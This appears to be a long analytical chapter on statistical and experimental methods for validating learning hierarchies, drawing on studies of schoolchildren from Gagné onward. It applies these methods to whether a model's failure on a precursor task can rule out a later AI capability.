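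Lucky guesses on the test of the higher skill also create exceptions. If the division test were a single question with four options, about ten of the 40 pupils who can neither subtract nor divide would guess correctly and appear able to divide but not subtract.

This reasoning assumes that a learner's slips on different questions are independent. A pupil who has a headache, or who misunderstands the layout of the page, will miss both questions for the same reason. The tester will then underestimate the error rate and may reject a true prerequisite. The problem is worse with AI models, because evaluators usually put every question to a model through the same prompt and software, and a fault in either can spoil all the answers.

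Learners who forget the lower skill after acquiring the higher one are another kind of exception, and a second question cannot detect them. Richard White therefore argued that researchers should teach the skills and test each one during the course, instead of testing once at the end. Bergan and Cancelli were not persuaded, as they explained in *A Structural Approach to the Validation of Hierarchical Training Sequences*, a report on Air Force training. White's only evidence that people forget skills in a different order from the one in which they learned them was a 1963 study by Gagné and Otto Bassler. That study used different questions for the later test, so it may have measured how well the learners generalised. White later suggested reconsidering the simpler method of testing once at the end. The question remains open for people, but testing during learning is the safer design, and it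 is easy to do for models with saved checkpoints.

A test of inclusion checks whether the people with the higher skill are a subset of the people with the lower one, which is trivially true when everybody has the lower one. A prerequisite claim therefore needs two comparisons. Exceptions, meaning people who have the higher skill without the lower one, should be no more common than test error would make them, and much rarer than they would be if the skills were unrelated. Desmarais and colleagues' second criterion, a chi-square test, makes the comparison with chance. The statistic is about 13.8 for subtraction and 0 for whistling, and values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level.

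Small samples also favour the claim. In a test of inclusion, the prerequisite claim stands unless the data contradict it, which seldom happens in a study with few learners. Suppose that one in twenty people with the higher skill lacks the lower one. A study with ten people who have the higher skill will find no exception 60% of the time, while a study with sixty will find none only about 5% of the time. Only learners with the *higher* skill count towards the sample size here, since nobody else can be an exception.

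### Latent-class models

C. Mitchell Dayton and George Macready published a more general method in 1976. According to Bergan and Cancelli, they showed that White and Clark's test and several others were special cases of it. The method assumes that each learner belongs to a hidden group, called a latent class, defined by the skills the learner actually has. For a lower and a higher skill, there are four possible classes: learners with neither skill, only the lower, both, or only the higher. To claim that the lower skill is a prerequisite for the higher is to claim that the "higher only" class is empty.

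Nobody observes the classes directly. The model links them to the answers through

$$P(\text{answers})=\sum_{k}\pi_k\prod_{j}P(\text{answer to question } j\mid \text{class } k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of learners in class $k$. A learner who has the skill that question $j$ tests gets it wrong with some slip probability, and a learner who lacks it gets it right with some guessing probability. The researcher finds the shares and error rates that make the observed answers most probable, uses them to predict how many learners should show each pattern of right and wrong answers, and compares the predictions with the counts.

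Two questions on each skill give sixteen possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The model without the "higher only" class has six unknowns: two class shares (the third follows from them), and a slip and a guessing probability for each skill. That is few enough for the data to contradict the model. One question per skill gives only four patterns for the same six unknowns, so the data cannot settle their values. A single pass or fail on each skill therefore cannot distinguish a learner who has both skills but slipped on the lower one from a learner who has only the higher one.

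The researcher can also fit a second model that includes the forbidden class and look at the share it receives. A share near zero supports the claim. A share of 8% means that about one learner in twelve can do the higher task without the lower skill, which is more informative than a verdict of "rejected". (The ordinary significance tables don't strictly apply here, because a share cannot go below zero.)

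Latent class models can also test claims about skills that can be learned by more than one route. Resnick and Wang describe a child who can tell which of two rows has more objects either by counting both rows or by pairing the objects off. Children who can pair but not count are exceptions to the claim that counting is necessary. The claim that a child needs either counting or pairing rules out only the class of children who can compare rows but can do neither. Carroll planned to test such claims by combining the tests of the two lower skills into one, which a child passes by passing either.

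The weak point of these models is their assumption that people either have a skill or don't. Van der Linden (1978), in *Forgetting, Guessing, and Mastery*, called this conception idealistic and compared two of Macready and Dayton's models with one in which learners differ by degree. Bergan and Cancelli relaxed the assumption by adding a class of learners in transition, who answer inconsistently because they are still acquiring the skill. They tested this on 317 high-school and university students, who solved algebra problems that the researchers had sorted into four skills. The answers supported only three skills. Some problems within a single skill were also harder than others, so a tester who picked only the hard ones would have failed learners who had most of the skill. Such checks should come before any test of order, because a claim that one skill precedes another means little if the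 questions don't measure two skills.

### What only an experiment can show

The methods so far all observe learners without teaching them. Resnick and Wang point out that a set of tasks can form a perfect scale even if teaching a lower task does not help people learn a higher one. A researcher therefore has to teach the lower task to find out whether it helps.

In 1974, the year of their review *Past and future research on learning hierarchies*, White and Gagné described an experiment for testing whether one skill is a prerequisite for another. As Bergan and Cancelli explain it, the researcher picks one link in a hierarchy and finds learners who lack both the lower and the higher skill but have everything else the higher skill is supposed to need. Half of them learn the lower skill. Then everyone takes the same lesson on the higher skill, and the researcher compares the two halves. If learners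 are assigned to the halves at random, quick learners should end up in both, and a difference in results can be attributed to teaching the lower skill.

Suppose that 80 learners take part, and 28 of the 40 who first learned the lower skill go on to master the higher one, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't. This shows strong positive transfer, but not that the lower skill is necessary, since 10 people mastered the higher skill without the extra teaching. They may have picked up the lower skill during the lesson on the higher one, as Gagné said bright pupils do. To check, the researcher can test all ten on the lower skill afterwards. If all ten pass, the results are consistent with the prerequisite claim. If four fail, and fail again on a second set of questions, they are exceptions to the claim, because they mastered the higher skill without picking up the lower one.

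Even a result of 28 against 0 would show only that learners need the lower skill to learn the higher one from the particular lesson used. That lesson may have been written for people who already have the lower skill, as when every example in a long-division lesson uses subtraction. To support a broader claim, a researcher has to test lessons that teach the higher skill in other ways, and a critic can always propose another.

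Experiments are also slow. Each link needs its own groups, and testing whether the hierarchy's order is the best one requires comparing it with the alternatives. Three skills can come in 6 orders, five in 120, and eight in 40,320. So most researchers tested the order of skills and did not test transfer. In their 1974 review, White and Gagné proposed that research on the validity of hierarchies was virtually at an end, because recent studies had supported the hierarchies. Three years later, John Cotton and two colleagues found no published study that suitably tested the transfer claim.

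Bergan and Cancelli hoped to save effort by estimating transfer from ordinary test results with structural equations, regression methods that assign each skill a direct effect on the next. They conceded that if these estimates disagreed with an experiment, the experiment would be the more valid demonstration. The two results would disagree whenever an unmeasured factor makes people good at both skills, as nearly always happens among schoolchildren.

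### General ability

A third example has 200 pupils, 100 older and 100 younger. Among the older pupils, 94 can read a clock and 55 can do long division. Among the younger pupils, 50 can read a clock and 5 can do long division. Within each age group, pupils who can't read a clock are as likely to be able to do long division as those who can.

In the two groups combined, 144 pupils can read a clock, 60 can divide, and the expected number of exceptions is 5.8. About 54 pupils pass both tests, 90 pass only the clock test and 50 pass neither. Rounded to whole pupils, these counts match the subtraction table. Gagné's index is 0.95, Carroll's ratio is about 0.65, and the chi-square result is as strong as before. Two unrelated skills have produced the same data as a strict prerequisite because older children are better at both.

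In this case a second clock question would help, since the exceptions really can't read a clock and would fail it too. But suppose ability alone determined which tasks pupils could do, so that the ablest 160 could read a clock and the ablest 60 could divide. Then there would be no exceptions, and the "higher only" class would be empty in both the test of inclusion and the latent-class model, as it would be for any easy task paired with a harder one.

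The obvious remedy is to compare learners of the same general ability. Item response theory, a family of models for test scores, does this with a number for each learner's ability, $\theta$, and a number for each task's difficulty, $b$. In the simplest version

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}},$$

and once $\theta$ is fixed, passing one task has no bearing on passing another. The model therefore predicts how many exceptions ability alone would produce. A learner whose ability equals the difficulty of the higher task, and is two units above that of the lower one, has a 50% chance of passing the higher and a 12% chance of failing the lower, which makes a 6% chance of being an exception. If real learners at that level are exceptions 6% of the time, the data give no reason to believe in a prerequisite. If they almost never are, something beyond ability links the tasks. Wilson (1989),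 in *Empirical examination of a learning hierarchy using an item response theory model*, applied a model of this family to a hierarchy in subtraction.

How well adjusting for ability works depends on where the ability score comes from. If every task in the test belongs to the same hierarchy, a learner's "ability" is largely their position in that hierarchy, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for. A score from unrelated tasks is better. An experiment avoids the problem. If researchers teach clock-reading to a random half of the pupils who lack it, those pupils will be no better than the rest at learning to divide.

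Schooling can produce a false order in much the same way. Phillips and Kane noted that children's answers reflect the order in which their teachers covered the material. If every school teaches rounding before common factors, few pupils will know common factors without also knowing rounding. Pretraining has no such syllabus, so this is less of a concern for language models, at least until developers add later training phases in a fixed order.

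General ability is a much bigger concern when testing models. The models available for comparison often differ mainly in overall strength, because developers build each new one with more computation, more data and better methods, and it improves at most things together. Suppose an evaluator gives 50 tasks to 12 models, and the models fall into the same order on every task. Across all 1,225 pairs of tasks, no model passes the harder task and fails the easier one. If the evaluator drew an arrow from the easier task to the harder in each pair that the models separate, the diagram would look like a hierarchy. It would contain no information about dependence, though, because the same diagram would appear if the tasks were unrelated.

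The effective sample is also smaller than the number of models tested. If four of the twelve models pass the higher test, only those four could have been exceptions. If the true exception rate were one in four, four models would still show no exceptions about one time in three, and failing the precursor test would be only weak evidence that a model lacks the higher capability. The four models are hardly independent, since they may share training text, design and sometimes a developer. Twenty checkpoints from one training run are one learner tested twenty times.

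Models with uneven skills are much more useful for testing a prerequisite claim than another strong model. Comparing two models with about the same overall score, one of which is much worse at the lower skill, tests the claim in a way that ranking models from weak to strong does not. If the model that is worse at the lower skill is just as good at the higher one, and repeated questions with good prompts confirm both results, there is serious doubt about the claim, even if the other models fit the predicted order.

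## What validation studies of learning hierarchies found

Studies of learning hierarchies usually found that learners who had a higher skill also had the skills below it. This would happen if the lower skills were prerequisites, but also if they were just easier, and for about ten years researchers did little to distinguish these explanations. Stricter tests later confirmed links more often between calculation rules where one contains the other than between ideas that learners can also grasp by intuition.

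### The early evidence

After the number-series study, Gagné's group turned to other parts of school mathematics. Phillips, who was also first author on the shuffled addition test, summarises the results in a review, *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*. Gagné and N. E. Paradise studied linear equations and reported high transfer to a new skill when learners had the skills beneath it and very little when they did not. In 1962 Gagné, Paradise and two colleagues tried several versions of a teaching programme and concluded that success at each level depended on mastery of the level below. A 1965 report from the University of Maryland Mathematics Project reached the same conclusion. Phillips thought little doubt remained about the general theory.

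The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a shuffled order of sums also passed the index Gagné used to judge links. Teaching every skill from the beginning removes the effect of earlier schooling, but not the effect of differences in how fast children learn.

When a learner passes the lower test but fails the higher one, Phillips blames the teaching, not the hierarchy. So if hardly anyone learns the final task from a lesson, the hierarchy remains almost untested, however many pupils take part.

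Henry Walbesser tried to improve on Gagné's index while evaluating *Science: A Process Approach*, an American science course for kindergarten to grade 6 that arranged hundreds of skills in hierarchies. He replaced the single index with three ratios:

- **Consistency:** of the learners who pass the higher test, the share who also pass the lower one.
- **Adequacy:** of the learners who pass the lower test, the share who also pass the higher one.
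- **Completeness:** of the learners who pass both tests or neither, the share who pass both.

The course's developers considered a hierarchy valid if and only if all three ratios were high. The consistency ratio is useful because it equals one minus the exception rate. But in the two invented schools used earlier, it is 0.90 both for whistling and long division and for subtraction and long division. Adequacy is 0.30 for whistling and 0.38 for subtraction, and completeness is 0.79 for whistling and 0.52 for subtraction. These numbers support Richard White's complaint that Walbesser's ratios measure how easy learners found the material. Walbesser and T. A. Eisenberg later increased the number of ratios to six, but there was still no significance test for the original three.

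### Teaching the skills that learners lacked

*A Study Investigating Two Hierarchical Models*, Murray's master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, describes two experiments that went further than counting passes and failures. In 1970 James Okey and Gagné worked with 135 chemistry students in grades 10 to 12. The final task was a solubility product calculation, which concerns how much of a barely soluble salt will dissolve in water, and they identified fifteen lower skills for it. They randomly split each of five classes in half. One half took the lesson while the other studied an unrelated topic. Okey and Gagné then added instruction on the lower skills, and the second half took the revised lesson and did significantly better than the first half on the final calculation.

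This is fair evidence that teaching the lower skills helps. It would be stronger if the first half had received as much extra teaching on something else, since more instruction on almost anything related to the topic might have raised the scores.

Alan Griffiths, who supervised Murray's thesis, noticed that fewer than 80% of the experimental group succeeded on nine of the fifteen lower skills, and fewer than 40% succeeded on four of those nine. If one of those four skills was necessary and its test measured it accurately, fewer than 40% of the group could have managed the final calculation. Okey and Gagné had the data to look for students who passed the calculation without the skill, but Griffiths objected that they did not investigate which students lacked which skills.

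The other experiment, by Virginia Wiegand in 1969, used a problem adapted from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. A toy car rolls down a slope and pushes a block, and the child has to work out how the height of the car, its weight and the weight of the block together determine how far the block moves. Piaget held that children can learn such tasks only once their general reasoning has developed far enough. Wiegand studied thirty children who had failed both this task and a similar one, and taught some of them the lower skills they were missing. Those children then did both tasks readily. A demonstration of the task made no significant difference. Taking the tests did not help either, except for children who already had the lower skills.

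Wiegand's result is harder to explain by extra attention, because she gave the other children something too. John Carroll, who had devised the corrected version of phi, still doubted that the particular skills were responsible. He thought that practising them might have shown the children that they could analyse the problem step by step, a general habit that some other exercise could have taught. Millie Almy worried that the children had learned one rule after another without any intuitive grasp of what the rules were about. Carroll's objection matters more for a prerequisite claim. If he was right, a child could reach the final task by learning different skills, and a test of the skills in Wiegand's study would wrongly rule that child out.

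Neither experiment taught one skill and withheld another, so neither could show which links in its diagram mattered. This may be why Cotton and his colleagues still found no suitable test of the transfer claim in 1977.

### White's review

White reviewed the field in 1973, in "Research into Learning Hierarchies". By Murray's account he found that nearly every study had at least one of four faults:

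- It tested too few learners.
- It described the skills imprecisely.
- It asked only one question about each skill.
- It tested the skills only after the whole lesson, or taught nothing at all.

No study had used a test of dependence that allowed for measurement error. In White's view, researchers had not reached a meaningful quantitative conclusion about a single step in any hierarchy.

That harsh verdict on the early evidence is hard to reconcile with the abstract of *Past and future research on learning hierarchies*, in which White and Gagné a year later called research on validity nearly finished. Some better-designed work had appeared by then, much of it in physics. White's doctoral thesis, *Learning graphical skill in kinematics* (1971), studied graphs of motion. R. D. Linke, also at Monash University in Australia, wrote a 1973 thesis on the order in which people acquire skills in reading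 graphs. Beeson (1974) cites both theses in *An analysis of skills in electrical science*. If White and Gagné had studies like these in mind, they may have been right about graphs and circuits, but a few studies in one school subject were not enough to settle whether learning hierarchies are valid for intellectual skills in general.

### The improved procedure

White's 1974 remedy was the procedure in which analysts test their own divisions of a task and then teach the skills to at least 150 learners. He also advised analysts to include every link that seems reasonably possible in the diagram, because the later tests can be used to remove links but not to find new ones. He recommended showing the diagram to experienced teachers and subject specialists.

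During the teaching programme, learners answer at least two questions on each skill straight after being taught it. Researchers then use White and Clark's test of inclusion to decide which links to remove. White suggested removing a link when the observed exceptions would have a probability of 5% or less if the link were real.

This deals with the four faults, but the step that divides skills has a weakness of its own. White counted two parts as separate skills wherever any pupils answered all the questions on one part correctly and all the questions on the other incorrectly. Suppose borrowing across one zero and borrowing across two zeros are really a single skill. A hundred pupils have it, each answers two questions of each kind, and each slips on one question in ten. The chance that a given pupil gets both questions of one kind right and both of the other wrong is

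$$2\times 0.9^2\times 0.1^2 = 0.0162.$$

Among a hundred pupils, that makes about 1.6 on average, and the chance of at least one is about 80%. Slips alone would therefore usually make White's rule split the skill in two. By 1973, White and Linke had written a test of difference that solves this by allowing for measurement error.

Griffiths also wanted a test of transfer in addition to the test of inclusion. He thought that White's reliance on programmed instruction tied the result to one way of teaching. If a hierarchy is general, it should also appear when pupils learn from a teacher or a textbook. This second objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to use a hierarchy with new kinds of learner. Griffiths also recommended testing the lower skills both during and after the teaching and giving priority to the later test, whereas White worried about forgetting.

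Phillips proposed a way to avoid repeating the teaching experiment for every set of skills. A researcher would order one set by some method that uses only test results, then teach it in that order and several others to randomly chosen groups. If the method's order turned out best, researchers could apply the method to new sets of skills without any teaching. But a method can succeed with fractions, where the easy skills happen to be steps in the hard ones, and fail on a subject where they are not.

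### How many exceptions to allow

Researchers using White and Clark's test also had to decide whether to tolerate a few exceptions that were not due to test error. White wanted none. Linke allowed them in 2% of learners, and Beeson, in 1977, allowed them in 5%. Griffiths preferred to relax the limit until an increasing number of links seemed to run in both directions.

A rival method, called ordering-theoretic, sets a limit on exceptions and makes no separate allowance for error. Griffiths found that it gave much the same hierarchies as White and Clark's test. In the whistling school, however, 6 of the 200 pupils (3%) can divide but not whistle, so a limit of 5% would make whistling a prerequisite of long division. A limit of 2% would reject whistling as a prerequisite, but it would also reject subtraction.

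These percentages understate how often learners with the higher skill are exceptions, because they are calculated from all the learners tested. If 5% of the 200 pupils are exceptions, that is 10 of the 60 who can divide, or one in six. The understatement grows as the higher skill becomes rarer.

### A hierarchy for momentum

In 1967 Ronald Raven tested 160 children aged five to eight and found that they could do his momentum tasks before they could do his speed task. This is nearly the reverse of the order suggested by the definition of momentum, which is mass multiplied by velocity. Raven concluded that a young child can have the concept of momentum without understanding its parts.

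Murray argues that the children had an intuition. One typical explanation was that heavier things have more push. A child can know that without being able to say what speed is, or to work out what happens when a truck's load doubles. Raven's result therefore shows that a task can seem to test the higher skill when it can be done without the supposed prerequisites, not that anyone can calculate momentum without mass and speed.

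Murray gave Raven's tasks to 45 children in grades 1 to 3. The order of difficulty largely matched the one Raven had reported, but only one of Raven's five links held, and that was with a limit of 5%. Murray saw this as support for White, who had argued that Raven's data were consistent with a hierarchy but did not imply one.

Murray also built a hierarchy of his own by asking Gagné's question, and tested 197 pupils in grades 1 to 8 at a school in St. John's. In the final task, a freight car moving at 10 miles per hour hits a stationary car of equal mass, and pupils had to work out how fast the two move once coupled together. The answer is 5 miles per hour, because the momentum stays the same while the mass doubles. Pupils had to give both the right answer and a correct reason. The skills below this task included seeing what a change of speed does when mass stays the same, and seeing how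 speed must change to keep momentum the same. Murray tested these both in words ("faster") and in numbers ("twice as fast").

He concluded that the pupils' answers supported his hierarchy with little change. The table gives his counts for four of the links to the freight-car task. "Right" means right on both questions about a skill, and "wrong" means wrong on both.

| Lower skill | Pupils compared | Final task right, lower skill wrong | Final task wrong, lower skill right | Did the link survive? |
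|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing speed, mass fixed, in words | 161 | 0 | 63 | Yes |
| Changing speed, mass fixed, in numbers | 162 | 2 | 26 | Yes |
| Changing speed, momentum fixed, in words | 158 | 8 | 27 | Only with a limit of 1% or 2% |
| Changing speed, momentum fixed, in numbers | 158 | 9 | 5 | No |

The eight exceptions were half of the 16 pupils, out of 158, who got both freight-car questions right. All eight failed both questions on a skill that was a prerequisite in the hierarchy, yet the link stayed in the hierarchy.

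It survived because pupils' results on the two freight-car questions agreed so poorly. Of 165 pupils, 36 got the first right and 42 the second. If the questions were unrelated, about 9 pupils would have got both right, but 16 did. White and Clark's test assumes that a pupil who gets only one question on the higher skill right was guessing. On that assumption, about 5 of the 16 guessed right twice and about 11 had the skill. Even if all 5 guessers were among the 8 exceptions, 3 of the 11 were exceptions too, or more than a quarter. The assumption probably overstates the guessing, since the pupils had to justify their answers. With more than a quarter as exceptions, failing the lower test is weak evidence about whether a pupil has the higher skill. Yet those 3 pupils are only about 2% of the 158 compared.

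For the link that failed, nine pupils solved the freight-car problem but got both questions on the lower skill wrong. Murray suggested that the two skills might still be related, because their test questions were about equally hard. Equal difficulty does not explain the result. If pupils needed the lower skill to solve the problem, those who solved it should have had that skill, even if it was no easier.

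The links that survived without any special allowance led to skills that many more pupils had. Fourteen of the 16 pupils who solved both freight-car problems were in grades 7 and 8, and pupils of that age would probably pass most of the easier tests anyway. Murray's measurements were also shaky. When he retested some of the pupils two weeks later, only 44% gave the same result on two of the questions. Murray did no teaching, so he followed White's procedure only in part. The study illustrates how a hierarchy can pass the best test of its day and still give poor grounds for inferring anything from a pupil's failure.

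### Which links held

Robertson and Richardson found a similar pattern to Raven's in 1975, with pupils reaching a physical idea before one of the ideas that define it. They tested 200 pupils in grades 7 to 10 on conservation, Piaget's term for recognising that a quantity stays the same when appearances change. Because physicists define speed as distance divided by time, Robertson and Richardson expected pupils to conserve time before speed. They counted a grade as having reached a concept when 75% of its pupils succeeded. Pupils reached speed by grade 7 and time only by grade 9.

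Piaget had described how this could happen. Young children judge that one car is faster because it overtakes another, which requires only noticing that the cars have changed order. They learn the physicist's definition of speed later. Since more pupils had the supposedly higher concept, the result is stronger evidence against the link than a few exceptions would be, at least for speed as these tasks measured it.

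Other studies had mixed results, sometimes within the same group of learners. Murray reports that in 1972 Bass and Montague wrote hierarchies and lessons for two physics problems, a balance and a cart held still on a slope. Results from the same ninth-grade students supported the hierarchy for the balance but not the one for the slope. Both problems require students to work out when opposing forces cancel, so it would be hard to predict from the subject matter which hierarchy would fail. In a study of displacement volume, the amount of water an object pushes aside, five of six predicted levels fell into the expected order. But 100 of the 120 children interviewed succeeded on the tasks leading up to that concept, which left few whose results could have contradicted the order.

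So nested rules tend to have a better validation record, though Murray's failed link is an exception. The most likely explanation is that most ways to succeed on a test that requires a written calculation use the same steps, while a learner who can look, compare or rely on experience has more ways to succeed without them. Gagné had already dropped factual knowledge from the theory after his weather lessons, and the physics studies suggest similar caution about applying it to intuitive understanding.

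The taxonomy of educational objectives that Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published in 1956 makes a much broader claim of the same kind. It sorts objectives into six levels, which from lowest to highest are knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation, and holds that in every subject each level builds on those below it. Phillips reports that Stoker and Kropp in 1964 and Herron in 1965 found that questions at higher levels were harder. Kropp, Stoker and Bashaw concluded in 1966 that the difficulty of their questions validated the taxonomy. This evidence shows only an order of difficulty, and that order depends on which questions the examiner writes. The levels are also too broad for failure at a lower level to imply failure at a higher one. A pupil who cannot give the date of the Battle of Hastings may still judge well between two chroniclers' accounts of it,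 if the examiner provides both.

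## What happens when teaching skips or reorders the steps

Most validation studies tested learners after ordinary schooling or one fixed lesson, so they could not show how the same learners would have done if steps had been reordered or skipped. Other researchers deliberately changed the order, but they usually compared average scores, which can show that a step helps. An AI evaluator who uses failure on a precursor task to rule out a later capability needs stronger evidence, showing that nobody acquires the capability without that step.

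Suppose that in one trial 90% of the children who first learn a lower skill go on to master the higher one, compared with 60% of those who go straight to the higher skill. In another trial the figures are 30% and 0%. Learning the lower skill first adds 30 percentage points in both trials, but only the second suggests that children need it. Even a large advantage doesn't show that the lower skill is necessary. If 70% succeed after being taught it and 5% succeed without being taught it, all of that 5% might have mastered the higher skill without the lower one, so the researcher also has to test them on the lower skill.

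### Lessons in scrambled order

Researchers could easily test the effect of order with programmed lessons by shuffling the steps, called frames, for half of the learners. *The Effects of Variations in a Self-Instructional Program on Instructional Outcomes* describes an Educational Testing Service project in which researchers randomly assigned 39 sixth-grade Spanish classes to an orderly or a scrambled programme. The pupils worked on it for 30 minutes a week, with no lessons from a teacher. After a semester, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three achievement and attitude outcomes.

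Spanish lessons may be easy to reorder, because a pupil can learn the word for "bread" before or after the word for "table". But Phillips mentions several studies, including a 1967 experiment by Payne, Krathwohl and Gordon, in which order made little difference even though the steps depended heavily on one another. He adds that some of these studies had design problems.

Phillips counts four studies that, by contrast, favor following a hierarchy: Niedermeyer, Brown and Sulzen (1969), Brown (1970), Callahan and Robinson (1973), and Phillips and Kane (1973). He reports that in all four, learners who followed a hierarchy finished sooner, made fewer errors and did better on a test of complex problems than learners with a scrambled lesson.

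That summary does not fit his own experiment with Kane. *Analyzing Learning Hierarchies Relative to Transfer Relationships Within Arithmetic* (Kane, 1971) evidently describes the same experiment. The researchers divided the addition of fractions with the same denominator into 11 skills, tested a large sample of children, and used seven methods to derive a hierarchy from the results, which produced seven different orders. They then randomly assigned fourth-graders to the seven orders, and the children worked through programmed lessons for 30 minutes a day until they finished. The children took a test on the final task, a test on subtracting fractions the next day, and another version of the first test two weeks later.

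According to Kane, order had little effect on the first test or the subtraction test, but it did affect what the children remembered after two weeks. By his description, all seven orders came from methods meant to produce a good order, so the experiment compared rival hierarchies and had no group with a deliberately scrambled lesson.

Later in the same review, Phillips reports more fully that no order was best on achievement, transfer, retention and time together, but that the children who followed the order from Walbesser's ratios did significantly better than the other six groups. I would be cautious about this result, because seven groups make 21 pairs, and three tests make 63 comparisons. If order had no effect, about three of those would still come out significant at the 5% level, unless the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons.

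The evidence for Brown's experiment looks better. Phillips reports Brown's conclusion that order matters when the tasks are complex, even for bright and fairly mature learners. Miller's 1969 summary of research on mathematical tasks is probably the fairest. Miller concluded that learners can master the separate skills in several ways, including when the skills are taught in random order, but that a logical order works best overall.

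If learners can do well after a scrambled lesson, the steps cannot form a strict chain in the simplest sense. Imagine a lesson of 11 steps, where a pupil can learn each step only after the one before, starts with none of them, and goes through the lesson once without turning back. In a random order, the pupil always learns step 1. The pupil learns step 2 only if it comes after step 1, which has a chance of 1/2, and also learns step 3 only if steps 1, 2 and 3 come in that order, a chance of 1/6. The expected number of steps learned is

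$$1+\frac{1}{2!}+\frac{1}{3!}+\dots+\frac{1}{11!}\approx 1.7,$$

and the chance of reaching the end is about one in 40 million. Real learners do far better than that, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for them. Perhaps they knew most of the steps already, or turned back, or worked out an early step from a later one that used it. In all of these cases the lower skill could still be necessary. Or perhaps they reached the later skill by an alternative route, in which case it is not. A comparison of final scores cannot separate these explanations, which is why Gagné could accept the result for adults and keep his theory.

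### Going straight to the target

Skipping steps is a harder test than reordering them. Since about 2019, Douglas Clements, Julie Sarama and their co-workers have run trials with young children in which teaching skips steps. They use learning trajectories, which combine a goal, a series of levels of thinking most children pass through on the way to it, and activities for each level. They distinguish these levels from the products of a task analysis like Gagné's because the levels come from watching how children think.

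Many advocates of direct teaching believe a teacher can save time by explaining the target skill at once. The idea is also popular in schools. More than 50 teachers told the researchers that their principals insisted on teaching only the skills due at the end of the year.

Clements, Sarama and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Learning Trajectory for Early Shape Composition*, compared teaching each level in turn with teaching only the target level. They used puzzles in which a child fills an outline with smaller shapes. At a low level, children fit a piece into its own outlined slot by trial and error. Later they choose pieces by side length, and at the target level they plan ahead, using angles as well as sides. The final sample was 145 preschoolers who started at least two levels below the target; 82 worked through each level in turn, and 63 worked only on target-level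 puzzles. Both groups had the same small amount of teaching, on average a little over eight sessions of nine minutes each.

The children taught level by level scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average. They also reached the target level more often, despite spending less time on it. The advantage appeared mainly on puzzles like those in the lessons.

If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, an effect size of 0.55 means that the average child taught level by level scored higher than about 71% of the children who skipped levels, and lower than the other 29%. The trial is therefore good evidence that lessons on the intermediate levels help, but it gives no reason to think that children need them.

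### Gifted children and addition

In *Efficacy of a Learning Trajectory Approach Compared to a Teach-to-Target Approach* (2020), Clements, Sarama and colleagues repeated the comparison with addition and subtraction. They chose two kindergarten classes in a programme for gifted children, because these children seemed the most likely to manage without the intermediate levels. The 13 children in one class each started one level above what they could already do and moved up from there. The other class, which had 12 children after one left, began with problems two to four levels up, such as finding how many balls a child had at first, given how many the child received and ended up with. These first problems used numbers from 21 to 100. Each child had about three hours of individual teaching.

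Six of the 13 children taught level by level rose at least one level between the pretest and the posttest, and the other seven stayed at the same level. In the class that skipped levels, one child rose part of a level, five stayed the same and six fell. The average share of correct answers rose from 18% to 28% in the level-by-level class and from 19% to 25% in the other, so the classes differed much less on this measure than in their changes of level.

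The declines are odd, because young children seldom unlearn addition in a month. The researchers suggest that teaching out of order may do harm, but the test probably explains part of the declines. Children in the level-by-level class also did much worse on the final test than in their last lessons, and the testers were strangers working at the end of the semester. In addition, randomly assigning treatments to two classes does not make the classes alike. Some of the researchers had published part of the teaching material, though an independent institution oversaw the design and confirmed the findings.

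For a prerequisite claim, the individual children are more informative than the averages:

- One boy in the class that skipped levels improved at five levels, including three well above his own. A third of his teaching was only one level up, so he had not skipped everything.
- A child in the level-by-level class missed the fourth level because the instructor left it out by mistake. The child still improved on problems at that level and at the one above.
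- A girl's score on simple problems fell from 60% to 40%. Before the lessons she had counted everything: for 6 + 3, six objects, then three, then all nine. Afterwards she tried the better method of starting from six and counting on, and made mistakes with it.

The girl's case shows that a failed test can be misleading. Someone who gave her only the second test would conclude that she was further from the target than she was, even though she had just begun to use a more advanced method.

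Clements and colleagues conclude that children learned more when they skipped fewer levels, though they do not conclude that children need to follow the levels exactly. The pattern of learning more with fewer skipped levels held between the classes, but within the class that skipped, they found little difference between children who had skipped more levels and children who had skipped fewer.

### Ten experiments together

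*Lessons Learned from 10 Experiments That Tested the Efficacy and Assumptions* lists ten experiments from the same project, with a verdict on how the levels are related. In the table, "target only" means the comparison group went straight to the target, and "ES" means effect size.

| Topic | Children | Comparison group | Advantage for teaching in order | Researchers' verdict on the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
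| Counting and recognising small numbers | 76 | Target only | Not significant | None, because of the method |
| The same | 180 | Target only | Not significant | None, because of the method |
| Composing shapes | 152 | Target only | ES 0.55 | Not necessary, strongly helpful |
| Addition and subtraction | 26 | Target only | Gains of 24% or more on several indicators | Not necessary, strongly helpful |
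| Patterns, pilot | 16 | Same activities, no order | ES 0.24, not significant | Somewhat helpful |
| Patterns | 48 | Same activities, no order | None; other group ahead on some measures | Somewhat helpful |
| Early arithmetic | 291 | Target only | Significant, but small for the most advanced | Not necessary, but nearly so for the least advanced |
| Measuring length | 189 | Reverse order; ordinary lessons | ES 0.32 over reverse order | Not necessary, highly helpful |
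| Cardinality | 20 | Target only | Not significant | None, because of the method |
| Cardinality | 15 | Target only | ES 1.3 for skill, 1.68 for concept | Necessary |

Half of the experiments found no significant advantage. The researchers attributed three of these results to their methods, and the two on patterns to a faulty trajectory and the kind of relation between its levels. They may be right in each case, but they did not scrutinize the positive results as closely, and an unexplained null result would have been informative. Calling the order "somewhat helpful" for patterns also goes beyond the data, because the unordered group did better on some measures in the larger of the two experiments.

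The trajectory used in the pattern experiments places translating a pattern into different objects, such as turning red-blue-red-blue into circle-square-circle-square, below identifying the part that repeats. The researchers now suspect that translating is harder, and that children do it better once they can identify the repeating part. They also noticed that teachers had labelled the patterns with letters (ABAB) in the unordered lessons too. Children may have learned the skipped level from these labels, as they often do from a lesson on a higher skill.

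In the arithmetic experiment with 291 kindergartners, the intermediate levels were almost indispensable for the children who knew least but mattered little for those who knew most, who had more knowledge to make up for the skipped levels. An AI model that fails one precursor task may be strong in many other areas, so it could resemble the advanced kindergartners more than the beginners.

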